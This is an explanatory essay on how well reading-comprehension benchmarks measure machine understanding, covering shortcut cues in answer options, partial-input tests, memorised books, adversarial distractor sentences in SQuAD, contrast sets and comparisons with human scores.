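In the Story Cloze Test, the system chooses a whole sentence instead of a word. It gets the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. People score 100% on this task. In one story, John acts silly to impress a woman at work, and she tells him to grow up. In the right ending, she is charmed and gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one, John is happy about the rejection.

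Crowdworkers wrote the endings, and the test's makers tried to ensure that the endings alone didn't show which one was right. The same person wrote both endings to a story, so a program couldn't tell them apart by their writers' habits. Each ending had to sound sensible on its own. The makers also tested nine simple programs, all of which scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) nevertheless got 72.4% with a program that never saw the stories. It used the length of the ending, sequences of up to five words, and strings of four characters. People evidently write differently when they have to write an ending that doesn't fit. Their wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words on average, against 8.75), with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". The right endings had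 more exclamation marks. None of these differences would help much alone, but the program could learn to combine them from 3,366 endings.

The best published score at the time was only 2.3 points higher. Schwartz and colleagues also trained a language model that did use the story. It scored 55% when it chose the more probable ending. Its score rose to 67.7% when they divided the probability of each ending given the story by its probability without the story, because this removes the advantage of endings made of common words. That was still below the score of the program that ignored the story. Combining the two programs gave 75.2%, a new record.

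So in 2017 a competitive score on this test was no evidence that a program could follow a story, because it could get that score from the style of the endings. A perfect score would have been some evidence, since style could not take a program to the level of people. By the usual correction for guessing, 72.4% on a two-way choice is what a system would get if it knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest at random.

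### A near-human score that disappeared

On a test of arguments, a program using such patterns did come close to people's scores. Each question has a claim, a reason for it, and two assumptions, called warrants, that could connect them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reader has to pick the warrant that supports the claim, "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", over the alternative, "All other search engines redirect to Google".

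Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained Google's language model BERT on this test. Its best run scored 77%, while people without training averaged 79.8%. The median of the 20 runs was only 71.2%, though, and people with some training scored 90.9%. Niven and Kao were still surprised that BERT did so well on a task that seems to require knowing what a search engine is.

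Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a clue to the right answer. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. Choosing the warrant with "not" in those questions and tossing a coin in the rest would give about 57% accuracy. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were also useful clues. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run reached 71%.

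Adding the reason brought the best run to 75%, and adding the claim instead brought it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71%, get 77%, and conclude that such patterns explain BERT's entire score. The sum isn't good evidence for that, because these are the best runs of separately trained programs and gains from different clues need not add up.

Their other experiment is much better. They negated every claim, which makes the other warrant the right one. If all other search engines redirect to Google, people's freedom to avoid Google doesn't protect them, and Google may well be a harmful monopoly. The new test contained both versions of each question. A program that considers only the warrants gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one right. BERT, trained on the original kind of question and given the complete arguments, averaged 50% on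 the new test and never exceeded 53%.

Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for BERT trained on the 1,210 examples of this test. But Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, found that BERT did use relevant knowledge on other questions, and that it was more accurate where it did. A program trained on a small set of questions learns whatever predicts the answers in that set, so the same model can rely on a shortcut in one test and on relevant knowledge in another.

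### Current models without the passage

Researchers can run a partial-input test on a large language model without retraining it, by leaving out the passage and asking only the question. The result then reflects what the model already knows as well as any clues in the wording.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports scores with and without the passage for 11 models on RACE, a reading test from English exams for Chinese middle-school and high-school students. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. The last column below applies the lower limit from the Children's Book Test:

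| Model | With passage | Without passage | Right among those missed without it, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 67.4% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 56.1% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.7% | 48.4% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 53.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 47.1% | 75% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly without the passage. It missed fewer than 4% when it had the passage, so the passage must have supplied at least 89% of the answers it had missed before. A system that relied only on guessing and general knowledge could not score 96% on this test.

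The guessable questions distort comparisons with people. Suppose a machine can answer 67% of a test without the passage and gets 60% of the rest right by reading. Its score is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.60 = 87%. A person who can answer 40% without the passage and gets 78% of the rest right by reading also scores 87%, despite being a much better reader. Comparing their reading requires scores with and without the passage for both, but reports of machines passing the human score seldom include either no-passage score.

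How much a passage helps depends on the model as well as the test. *EpiQAL* (2026) tested four models on questions about epidemiology articles. On one part of the benchmark, the right article raised the scores of two models by 20 and 24 points, while the other two showed little measurable benefit. The models did worse with an unrelated article than with none, so they were not ignoring the article. A partial-input test that swaps in a wrong passage, without retraining, can therefore underestimate how much a model could answer with no passage.

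Whether a model can answer a question without the passage also depends on the kind of detail the question asks for. In *MGAL* (2026), a test on long documents, average accuracy fell from 73% to 31% when the document was missing. The model could still give 2030 as the target year in a question about malaria, because that is public knowledge. But when asked how many obstacles a document mentions, it answered "many" instead of two.

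*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* removes both the passage and the question, leaving the model only the answer options. On five reading benchmarks, models did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer position. The researchers then told the models to eliminate unlikely options, or to imagine a passage that would make one of them right. Accuracy was about the same with either instruction as without, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But similar accuracy doesn't show that a model uses either method when it isn't told to.

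Tests of knowledge give more direct evidence. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options without the questions, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test. They then examined 180 of the explanations that three models wrote before choosing their ARC answers. Sometimes a model picked an option for a poor reason, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question was. Their guesses at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when they chose the right answer and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one.

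A written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat the ones in their study as soft evidence even though those explanations passed three checks. They argue that success on partial input isn't always a flaw, because reconstructing a science question takes some knowledge of science, which the test is meant to measure. This defence is weaker for a reading test, because working out what a missing passage probably said takes intelligence and knowledge but isn't reading. Guessing this way also fails whenever the passage contains something unexpected.

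Their work also suggests how to repair some questions. One asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. However, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* finds that making the wrong options harder didn't reliably stop models from exploiting the options. The paper compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options, and finds that models trained to reason at length are especially good at exploiting them.

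### HellaSwag and its endings

HellaSwag resembles the Story Cloze Test. The system gets the beginning of a video description or how-to article and chooses the best of four continuations. The benchmark is meant to test common sense. People score about 95%, and developers still report scores on it for new models. The wrong continuations come from OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, which often produced nonsense. In one wrong continuation, you can improve the colour of a car seat "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

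In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions for faults, and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. Gemini flagged implausible wrong options in 85% of the questions and more than one acceptable answer in 8%. When they removed the beginnings of the texts, an average of 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. They conclude that HellaSwag has poor construct validity, meaning that it does a poor job of measuring the ability it is said to measure.

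The options are plainly faulty, but the 68% is weaker evidence against them than it seems. When a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 judged each continuation by its probability, it got about 84% right with the beginning and 62% without it. Two independent sets of answers with those accuracies would agree on about 54% of the questions because both are often right. This model's two sets agreed on 71%.

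When Qwen could see all four options together, it got 92% of the questions right with the beginning and 70% without it. It got 24% right only with the beginning and 2% right only without it, so the beginning helped it answer most of the questions it had otherwise missed. HellaSwag does measure some use of context, but a model can answer most of the questions without the beginning.

Chizhov and colleagues also report that at least one of ten models could answer 75% of the questions without the beginning. This means little, because ten independent blind guesses at a four-way question would include the right answer 94% of the time. But all ten models answered the same 18% correctly, which would almost never happen by chance, so those questions can be answered without the beginning.

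Besides faulty options, another possible explanation is that the models trained on the questions. Chizhov and colleagues think this is not the main cause, partly because many wrong answers also stayed the same when the beginning was removed. A model that had memorised the answers should have got these questions right. Some of the right answers could still come from memory, and the researchers say they can't rule this out for models whose training data is secret.

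*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes every noun from tests that mostly ask whether one sentence follows from another. On one of these tests, MNLI, the model OLMo 3 32B kept 70% of its advantage over guessing. On ANLI, a harder test of the same kind, it kept between 17% and 23%, depending on the round. Without the nouns, it is rarely possible to tell whether one sentence follows from another, so a model could earn most of a high MNLI score without understanding the sentences.

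### Texts that a model already knows

A model can also answer the questions without the passage if it trained on the book the passage comes from. GPT-2 had this problem with the Children's Book Test. Radford's team found one of the test books, Rudyard Kipling's *The Jungle Book*, in the model's training data.

To look for such overlaps, Radford and colleagues measured what share of the eight-word sequences in each benchmark also appeared in the training text. For LAMBADA, the average was 1.2%. When they left out every passage with any overlap, GPT-2's accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. On CoQA, which consists of conversations about documents, about 15% of the news articles were in the training data, and GPT-2 scored about three points higher on those. They conclude that overlap gave a small but consistent advantage, but they did not report how much *The Jungle Book* would have raised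 GPT-2's score.

This method requires the training data, which most developers keep secret. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tests for memorised books without that data, using cloze questions that nobody should be able to answer from the passage alone. Each item is a passage of 40 to 60 tokens from a novel, with a character's name removed and no other names in it. In one, the narrator is expecting a stranger, but someone else pushes the door open, and the passage gives no hint of whose name is missing.

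Chang and colleagues took 100 such passages from each of 571 works of fiction. One of the researchers tried to fill the gaps from the passages alone and got none right. Always answering "Mary" would be correct 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 filled 98% of the gaps correctly for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% for the first Harry Potter novel and 74% for *The Scarlet Letter*. It averaged 24% on novels from before 1923 and 2% on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States.

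Like this test, the Children's Book Test asks for a missing name in a novel, but its passages contain the name, so a high score may come from reading them. A high score on this test has to come from information outside the passage.

GPT-4 generally scored highest on books with many copies on the web. For works published before 1928, the correlation between its score and the number of Google results for phrases from the book was 0.74. The Children's Book Test takes its stories from Project Gutenberg, whose books also appear on many other websites, so current models may well have memorised many of them. Chang and colleagues also found that GPT models were better at other tasks on memorised books, such as working out when a book was first published. A model's high score on famous novels may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on little-known ones.

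A high name-cloze score is strong evidence that a model knows a book, though it may not have memorised the exact words. GPT-4 completed a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* about a family going to plant yams, for example, but someone who knew only a summary of the novel might guess that the missing name is Okonkwo. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model doesn't know a book, because a model can train on a book, remember a good deal of the plot and still be unable to say who opened a particular door. *OWL* (2025), which applies similar tests across languages, finds high scores for famous titles such as *Of Mice and Men* and almost none for less prominent ones.

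None of these checks shows how much of a benchmark score comes from memory. Searching for identical text can miss translations and plot summaries. A score obtained without the passage includes answers from such sources, but it also includes good guesses and answers from general knowledge.

Test makers can instead remove the questions that models can answer from memory. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 11,584 questions about 103 novels. They gave the questions to four leading models without the books and discarded any that at least one model could answer. Only 1,124 questions remained after this and other checks, and this check removed most of the rest. On the remaining questions, no model they tested without the books scored above 11.7%.

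Du and colleagues take the 11.7% score as confirmation that high scores on their test require real comprehension. But they had removed the questions that strong models could answer from memory, so we should expect a low score. A newer model that knows the novels better might score higher without being given the text. The filter also leaves an unusual set of questions, probably about more obscure details than most readers would ask about.

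New texts are a more reliable solution. *OKBench* (2025) generates questions automatically from recent news. People who answered before seeing the articles got only 10% right. When given the article, all but the smallest models scored near the maximum. A model can't have memorised an article that appeared after its training ended, so these scores are good evidence that current models can find answers in a text they have never seen.

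### When a partial-input test misleads

A successful partial-input test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the complete question uses it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also points out. The copy of the Gated-Attention Reader that got 50.6% of the names without the passage had been trained on questions without usable passages, so it could rely only on the questions. The copy that got 74.9% had both the questions and the passages, and may have found many of the same names by using the passages.

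To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to give it the complete question with something changed. Niven and Kao did this by negating the claims. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes the same approach for pairs of sentences, where a model that bases its answer on one sentence will tend to keep that answer when the other changes.

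A failed partial-input test does not prove that a benchmark is sound, either. The failure of the nine programs on the Story Cloze Test did not prove that its endings were free of clues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that a benchmark can contain clues that no such test can detect. They took SNLI, a benchmark in which the system decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and added a code word to each sentence. A in the first sentence means "follows" if the second sentence has B, "contradicts" if it has F, and "neither" if it has D. Other code words in the first sentence pair with B, D and F differently, so that each code word on its own occurs equally often with all three answers.

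A single sentence's code word tells a program nothing about the answer, but a program that sees both sentences can look up the pair of code words and get every answer right without understanding either sentence. The benchmark would pass the partial-input test even though it wouldn't measure comprehension.

Nobody plants code words in real benchmarks, but Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the original SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% when given only the second sentence. Adding one word from the first sentence, its last noun, raised the score to 74.6%, a net gain of 15% of the questions it had missed. In one of the questions BERT got right only with the added word, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the word is "camera". A person couldn't use that word to work out the answer, but children near cameras are usually smiling in the training examples, so BERT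 correctly answered that the sentences contradict each other.

Test makers sometimes use partial-input programs to throw out easy questions when building a benchmark. SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, used wrong answers chosen so that a group of such programs could not spot them. BERT, which saw the complete questions, soon solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that questions selected this way may be just hard enough to defeat the programs used to select them.

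## Do high scores survive changes to the text and the questions?

A reader who understands the story about Anna and the key could answer the same kind of question about a different story. An extra sentence about the pedlar's cousin, who once hid a coin in a teapot, shouldn't affect the answer. But if Anna took down an old lantern in sentence 7 and put the key inside it, the answer should change from "clock" to "lantern".

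Researchers have changed both the texts and the questions in existing reading benchmarks. If a program's score depends on patterns found only in one benchmark, some of these changes will lower it, and the original score is a poor guide to how well the program reads other texts. Human scores on the altered questions matter too, because a change may have made the questions harder for people as well.

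### A misleading sentence at the end

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A leading program that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

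Software wrote the first draft of each sentence, and people corrected it:

1. The software changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces names and numbers with similar ones, and other words with their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
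3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers throw out any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

This produced up to five sentences per question. In the main experiment, Jia and Liang tried them all and counted only the worst result. They also ran a milder version with one sentence chosen at random. These are the F1 scores on 1,000 questions:

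| | Original | One random sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, vote of three | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of 16 programs | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Best of the 16 on the original questions | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |

The 13-point drop in people's scores in the main experiment is misleading because it can include chance mistakes. Suppose three people voting on an answer are right 95% of the time, whatever sentence is added. If five such groups each get a different sentence and all five must be right, the score is 0.95⁵ = 77%, a drop of 18 points even though the sentences misled nobody. The programs always give the same answer to the same text, so these chance mistakes lower only people's scores. The test with the random sentence is a fairer comparison, and in it people lost 3.4 points while the programs lost about 29.

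Among the four programs that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of wrong answers came from the added sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3%, and the rest were ordinary mistakes.

The programs seem to have looked for text that resembled the question. One of them, an ensemble called BiDAF, did better when the question repeated the paragraph's wording. The question shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where BiDAF's answer stayed correct, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it didn't. Looking for similar text works well on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs, which seldom contain two sentences that resemble the question.

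Jia and Liang also trained a single BiDAF model on paragraphs with added sentences. Its score on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like Jeff Dean as answers. A good score on an altered test can therefore also come from a shortcut if the model was trained on the same alteration.

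Jia and Liang's paper appeared in July 2017, six months before Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score on SQuAD. The two companies' systems were not among the 16 it tested, but its results were already good reason to doubt that a high SQuAD score meant careful reading.

### New passages from Wikipedia and elsewhere

Researchers had also been comparing their programs on the same SQuAD questions for years. If they keep whichever design scores best, some of the designs they keep will have scored well partly because they happened to suit those questions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it would make the best scores overstate how well the programs do even on other Wikipedia paragraphs.

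To test whether high SQuAD scores hold up on new text, Miller and colleagues, who supplied SQuAD's strongest human baseline, made a new test from 48 other Wikipedia articles. They followed the original procedure closely, with the same instructions, time per task and inflation-adjusted pay. They then made similar tests from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each test has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions. The researchers ran more than 100 programs on all four tests and answered about 1,000 questions from each themselves.

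A program's drop from the old test to a new one has three possible sources:

old score − new score = overfitting + effect of the different texts + chance

The new Wikipedia test uses the same kind of text as the old one, and chance accounts for only about 0.6 points either way, so a large drop would have been a sign that the programs had overfitted to the old test. The programs' scores fell by 1.5 points on average. The human score fell by 2.7 points, as did the score of XLNet, the best program. People couldn't have overfitted to the old test, so the new questions were probably a little harder.

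The product reviews gave a very different result:

| F1 score | SQuAD | New Wikipedia test | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after practice | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT, large version | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF, a later version | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

On questions about newspaper articles, the programs scored an average of 3.8 points lower than on SQuAD, and people scored 0.1 points lower. The programs' average drop was 14.0 points on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, compared with 2.9 and 3.0 for people. XLNet tied with people on SQuAD but scored ten points below them on the Amazon reviews.

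It is not obvious why the programs' scores dropped. The reviews more often require outside knowledge to connect the question with the text (19% of a sample, against 8% for SQuAD), but when Miller and colleagues adjusted for this, it explained almost none of the drop. The types of answer and the grammar of the questions didn't explain much either. More varied training helped at least one program, Delphi, which had trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. It beat every SQuAD program on Reddit and Amazon but still scored below people. Many other programs with the same extra training did hardly any better than those without it.

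Even so, each additional point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 additional points on the reviews. The gap between programs and people on the reviews shrank from 36 points for the BiDAF version in the table to 6 for XLNet-123, a variant of XLNet. SQuAD was therefore a good guide to which program was better, even on texts it didn't contain, but a poor guide to how programs compared with people, whose scores, unlike the programs', hardly depended on the source of the text.

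### Small edits that change the answer

Adding an irrelevant sentence tests whether a program can ignore it, while editing a question so that its answer changes tests whether the program notices a relevant difference. Niven and Kao made the second kind of change by negating the claims in their argument test, and BERT's score fell to chance.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ten benchmarks in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. One passage describes a man named Tom Ransome as "now a dissolute alcoholic". The question is whether Tom is likely to drink every other night, and the answer is yes. In the edited version, Tom "keeps very healthy habits", so the answer is no. Experts, usually the people who had built the benchmark, made the edits by hand and did not choose them to defeat a particular program. An original question and its edited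 versions form a contrast set.

The table gives results for four of the reading benchmarks. Quoref tests working out who or what an expression refers to, ROPES tests applying a general statement to a new situation, and DROP tests counting and arithmetic with facts from a paragraph. The programs were among the best available for each benchmark.

| | Program, original | Program, edited | Program, whole set right | People, original | People, edited |
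|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | | |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | | |

The program came within three points of the human score on the original questions in BoolQ, the yes/no test from SuperGLUE, but its score fell 15 points on the edited questions.

When a DROP question asks which of two events came first, the paragraph usually describes them in the order they happened. Some of the edits reversed the order of events, and others made a question harder by adding a step of reasoning. The program scored 67.5 on the questions with an extra step but only 47.3 on those with reordered events. This suggests that the program relied on the usual order, since reordering shouldn't make a question much harder for someone who reads the dates.

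The human scores come from the researchers, who answered questions that others in the group had edited. They describe their results on the original and edited questions as comparable, which slightly overstates the similarity for Quoref, where they lost 6.8 points and the program lost 15. They answered at least 100 questions of each kind on each benchmark. With 100, the standard error of the difference is nearly four points, so their drop on Quoref could be mostly chance or could be almost as large as the program's. On ROPES, the researchers lost 3 points and the program lost 15. The researchers lost about a point or less on each of the two other benchmarks they tried, one about film reviews and the other about arguments. The edits probably made the Quoref questions somewhat harder for everyone, but greater difficulty can't account for most of what the programs lost on the other benchmarks.

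Gardner and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal a fault in a program but can't rule one out, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Does a failure show a missing ability?

The programs in these three experiments did badly on altered questions, but failure doesn't always mean that the ability is absent. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies a distinction that linguists and psychologists have long used for people. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do when asked to show it. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They evidently do expect things to fall and just have poor control of their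 hands.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving the machine human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, and giving each a version of the task that suits it. The examples are mostly about recognising images. Some image programs confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it looks because the program must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they chose the program's label more often than chance would predict.

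Reading tests have similar problems. GPT-2 lost points on LAMBADA because it didn't know that the missing word had to end the text, and crowdworkers lost points on SQuAD because they didn't know how many words to mark. XLNet may have had the crowdworkers' problem on the New York Times articles. It lost nearly 10 points of F1 there but 40 points of exact match, so it must often have found roughly the right words but marked a few too many or too few. The exact-match score alone would therefore understate how well XLNet read the articles.

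The objection doesn't explain the other results as well. The Amazon test differed from SQuAD only in its texts, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the drop. In the test with added sentences, BiDAF may have been able to check whether a sentence answered the question but never needed to. Firestone describes a similar case in image programs that classified objects by texture, so that they labeled a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. They began to use shape once researchers trained them on pictures in which texture was no help. BiDAF had the same kind of opportunity when Jia and Liang retrained it, but it learned to ignore the last sentence instead. That makes it more likely that the 2017 program lacked the ability, or at least couldn't learn it from that training.

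People fail on altered questions too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial imagination by moving something in a scene and asking participants to work out the consequences. They answered 84% of the questions correctly when the movement didn't change the answer, but only 68.5% when it did. On one type of question about depth, they scored 54%, close to chance, and every wrong answer would have been right before the movement. Someone would surely have concluded that a program with these errors couldn't imagine movement at all, but the errors don't show that about people, because on 91% of the questions that two participants answered, at least one was right.

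Current models did better than people on this test. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of the questions that compare objects and 85.6% of those that require judging a distance, while people correctly answered 87.2% and 71.3%. The comparison is only approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the bias of measuring other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. The best protection is to test people on the same altered questions, as all three groups did with SQuAD and the contrast sets. Without the human scores, we might have attributed the full drop on Quoref and the small drop on the new Wikipedia test to flaws in the programs.

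### Current models on short texts

The programs in the three SQuAD and contrast-set experiments date from 2020 or earlier, so their weaknesses are not a reliable guide to those of 2026 models. The OKBench results on recent news articles suggest that current models handle new short texts very well. Questions with no answer in the text, which the first version of SQuAD left out, were no longer an obvious weakness by 2021. The best system was by then scoring higher than people on the second version, which includes them, although it had tens of thousands of examples from which to learn what such questions look like.

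Models still occasionally fail questions that look trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure how often this happens. It has 544 questions that most people should find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on every attempt.

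The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Under the stricter rule, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five scored 100%. In Firestone's terms, this suggests that they have the competence to answer these questions but sometimes fail to use it.

A large part of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from the stricter way of counting. A model that makes random errors on 3% of its answers will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower.

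Most of the errors had nothing to do with reading. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, such as miscounting objects in a picture or misjudging their position. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 228 of the 544 questions consist only of text. Suppose that a model gets 3% of the whole exam wrong and that its errors divide between vision and everything else in the same proportions. Even if all of the non-visual errors fell on the text-only questions, its error rate on those would be

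0.03 × 0.27 × 544 / 228 = 1.9%.

Many of the text-only questions are about arithmetic or following rules, so this doesn't measure reading either. But it suggests the best models have only a small problem with short, simple texts. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much more with text than with pictures.

It is hard to say whether people would be more reliable. Even if most people can answer a question, each of them might not answer it correctly in all four versions and on every attempt. In the vote experiment on SQuAD, ordinary slips added up quickly when every answer had to be right. For some uses, though, a model's reliability matters regardless of how people would do. A model that misreads one clause in 50, at random, has only about a 55% chance of reading all 30 important clauses in a contract correctly.

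### Whole novels

The tests described so far mostly use texts of a few sentences to a few pages. Reading a novel also requires connecting events hundreds of pages apart, and at first, high scores on paragraphs did not carry over to this skill.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) used novels published in 2023 and 2024, so that models were less likely to know them already. Readers of the books wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. A model received the whole book and one claim at a time, and got credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored highest of the 11 models, at 55.8%, and none of the five openly available models did better than chance. Models averaged 59.8% on pairs that a single sentence of the book could settle and 41.6% on those that required reasoning about the book as a whole.

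Models had already scored 100% on a popular test that hides one sentence in a long text and asks for the information in it. That test evidently measured searching more than reading. Even the pairs that depended on a single sentence were much harder for models, perhaps because a hidden sentence about an unrelated subject stands out, while a sentence that proves or disproves a claim about a novel need not resemble the claim.

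Some models have since become much better at this. Du and colleagues tested 12 models in January 2026 on novels that averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. Most still struggled, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a clear exception. Google has since released several newer models, so the best scores are probably higher now. Du and colleagues also compared giving a model the whole book with having it search for relevant passages. Models could do much better with the whole book, which suggests that they made some use of the wider text.

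A human score is harder to define for a novel than for a paragraph. A book of 250,000 tokens has nearly 200,000 words and takes an adult more than 12 hours to read. The model has the entire text available while it answers. People who answer from memory will forget minor characters and get some questions wrong for reasons that have little to do with how well they understood the story. Those who can look things up will do better, but their scores will depend on how much time they get and how patiently they search. People should be allowed to search if the goal is to find out whether a machine could replace a researcher checking facts in a long document. If the goal is to compare how well people and machines follow a plot, it would make more sense to ask about events and motives that an attentive reader would remember.

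## What would count as comprehension?

Current models answer most questions about a short text correctly, but researchers disagree about whether that amounts to comprehension. Some define comprehension by what a reader can do with a text. Psychologists more often define it by what the reader works out about the events described, and some linguists say it requires connecting words to the world. A score above the human baseline is good evidence of comprehension under some of these definitions and almost worthless under others.

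### Answering any question about the text

Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, propose that a person or machine that can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. They trace the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation. They regard answering questions as sufficient for understanding but not necessary. For example, someone who follows a recipe and produces the right cake has understood the recipe without answering any questions about it.

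In 2013, Christopher Burges proposed that a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer every question about it that most native speakers can answer, in a way those speakers would accept. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021) quote this definition in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*.

Beating the human score isn't enough to meet this definition. Suppose that most people can answer the same 90 of a test's 100 questions. A machine that scores 92 might get the ten hard questions right and miss eight that nearly everyone finds easy. Another machine might answer only those 90, and so meet Burges's standard on this test without beating the human score. The total score doesn't show whether a machine meets the standard, so one has to look at which questions it missed.

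If comprehension is the ability to answer questions, a test score measures it directly, but only for the kinds of question in the test. Gardner and colleagues observe that most existing questions are about who did what in a single sentence. They would add questions about what a text implies. For example, a reader who learns that Bill loves Mary and that Mary has just been diagnosed with cancer should know that Bill will be sad. Questions could also cover whether the writer wanted to inform or persuade. Gardner and colleagues would leave out questions that depend on an unrelated fact, such as the population of a country that the passage only mentions.

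### From a few answers to the rest

Examiners ask a few questions and assume that a pupil who gets them right could answer many others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and also write faulty haikus, so a person who defines the form correctly can usually write one correctly too.

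"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation *f* of a concept as a function that labels every possible use of the concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that rules out every human misunderstanding, so a person whose interpretation agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A language model may have an interpretation that no person would have. It could then pass the whole keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. This is potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

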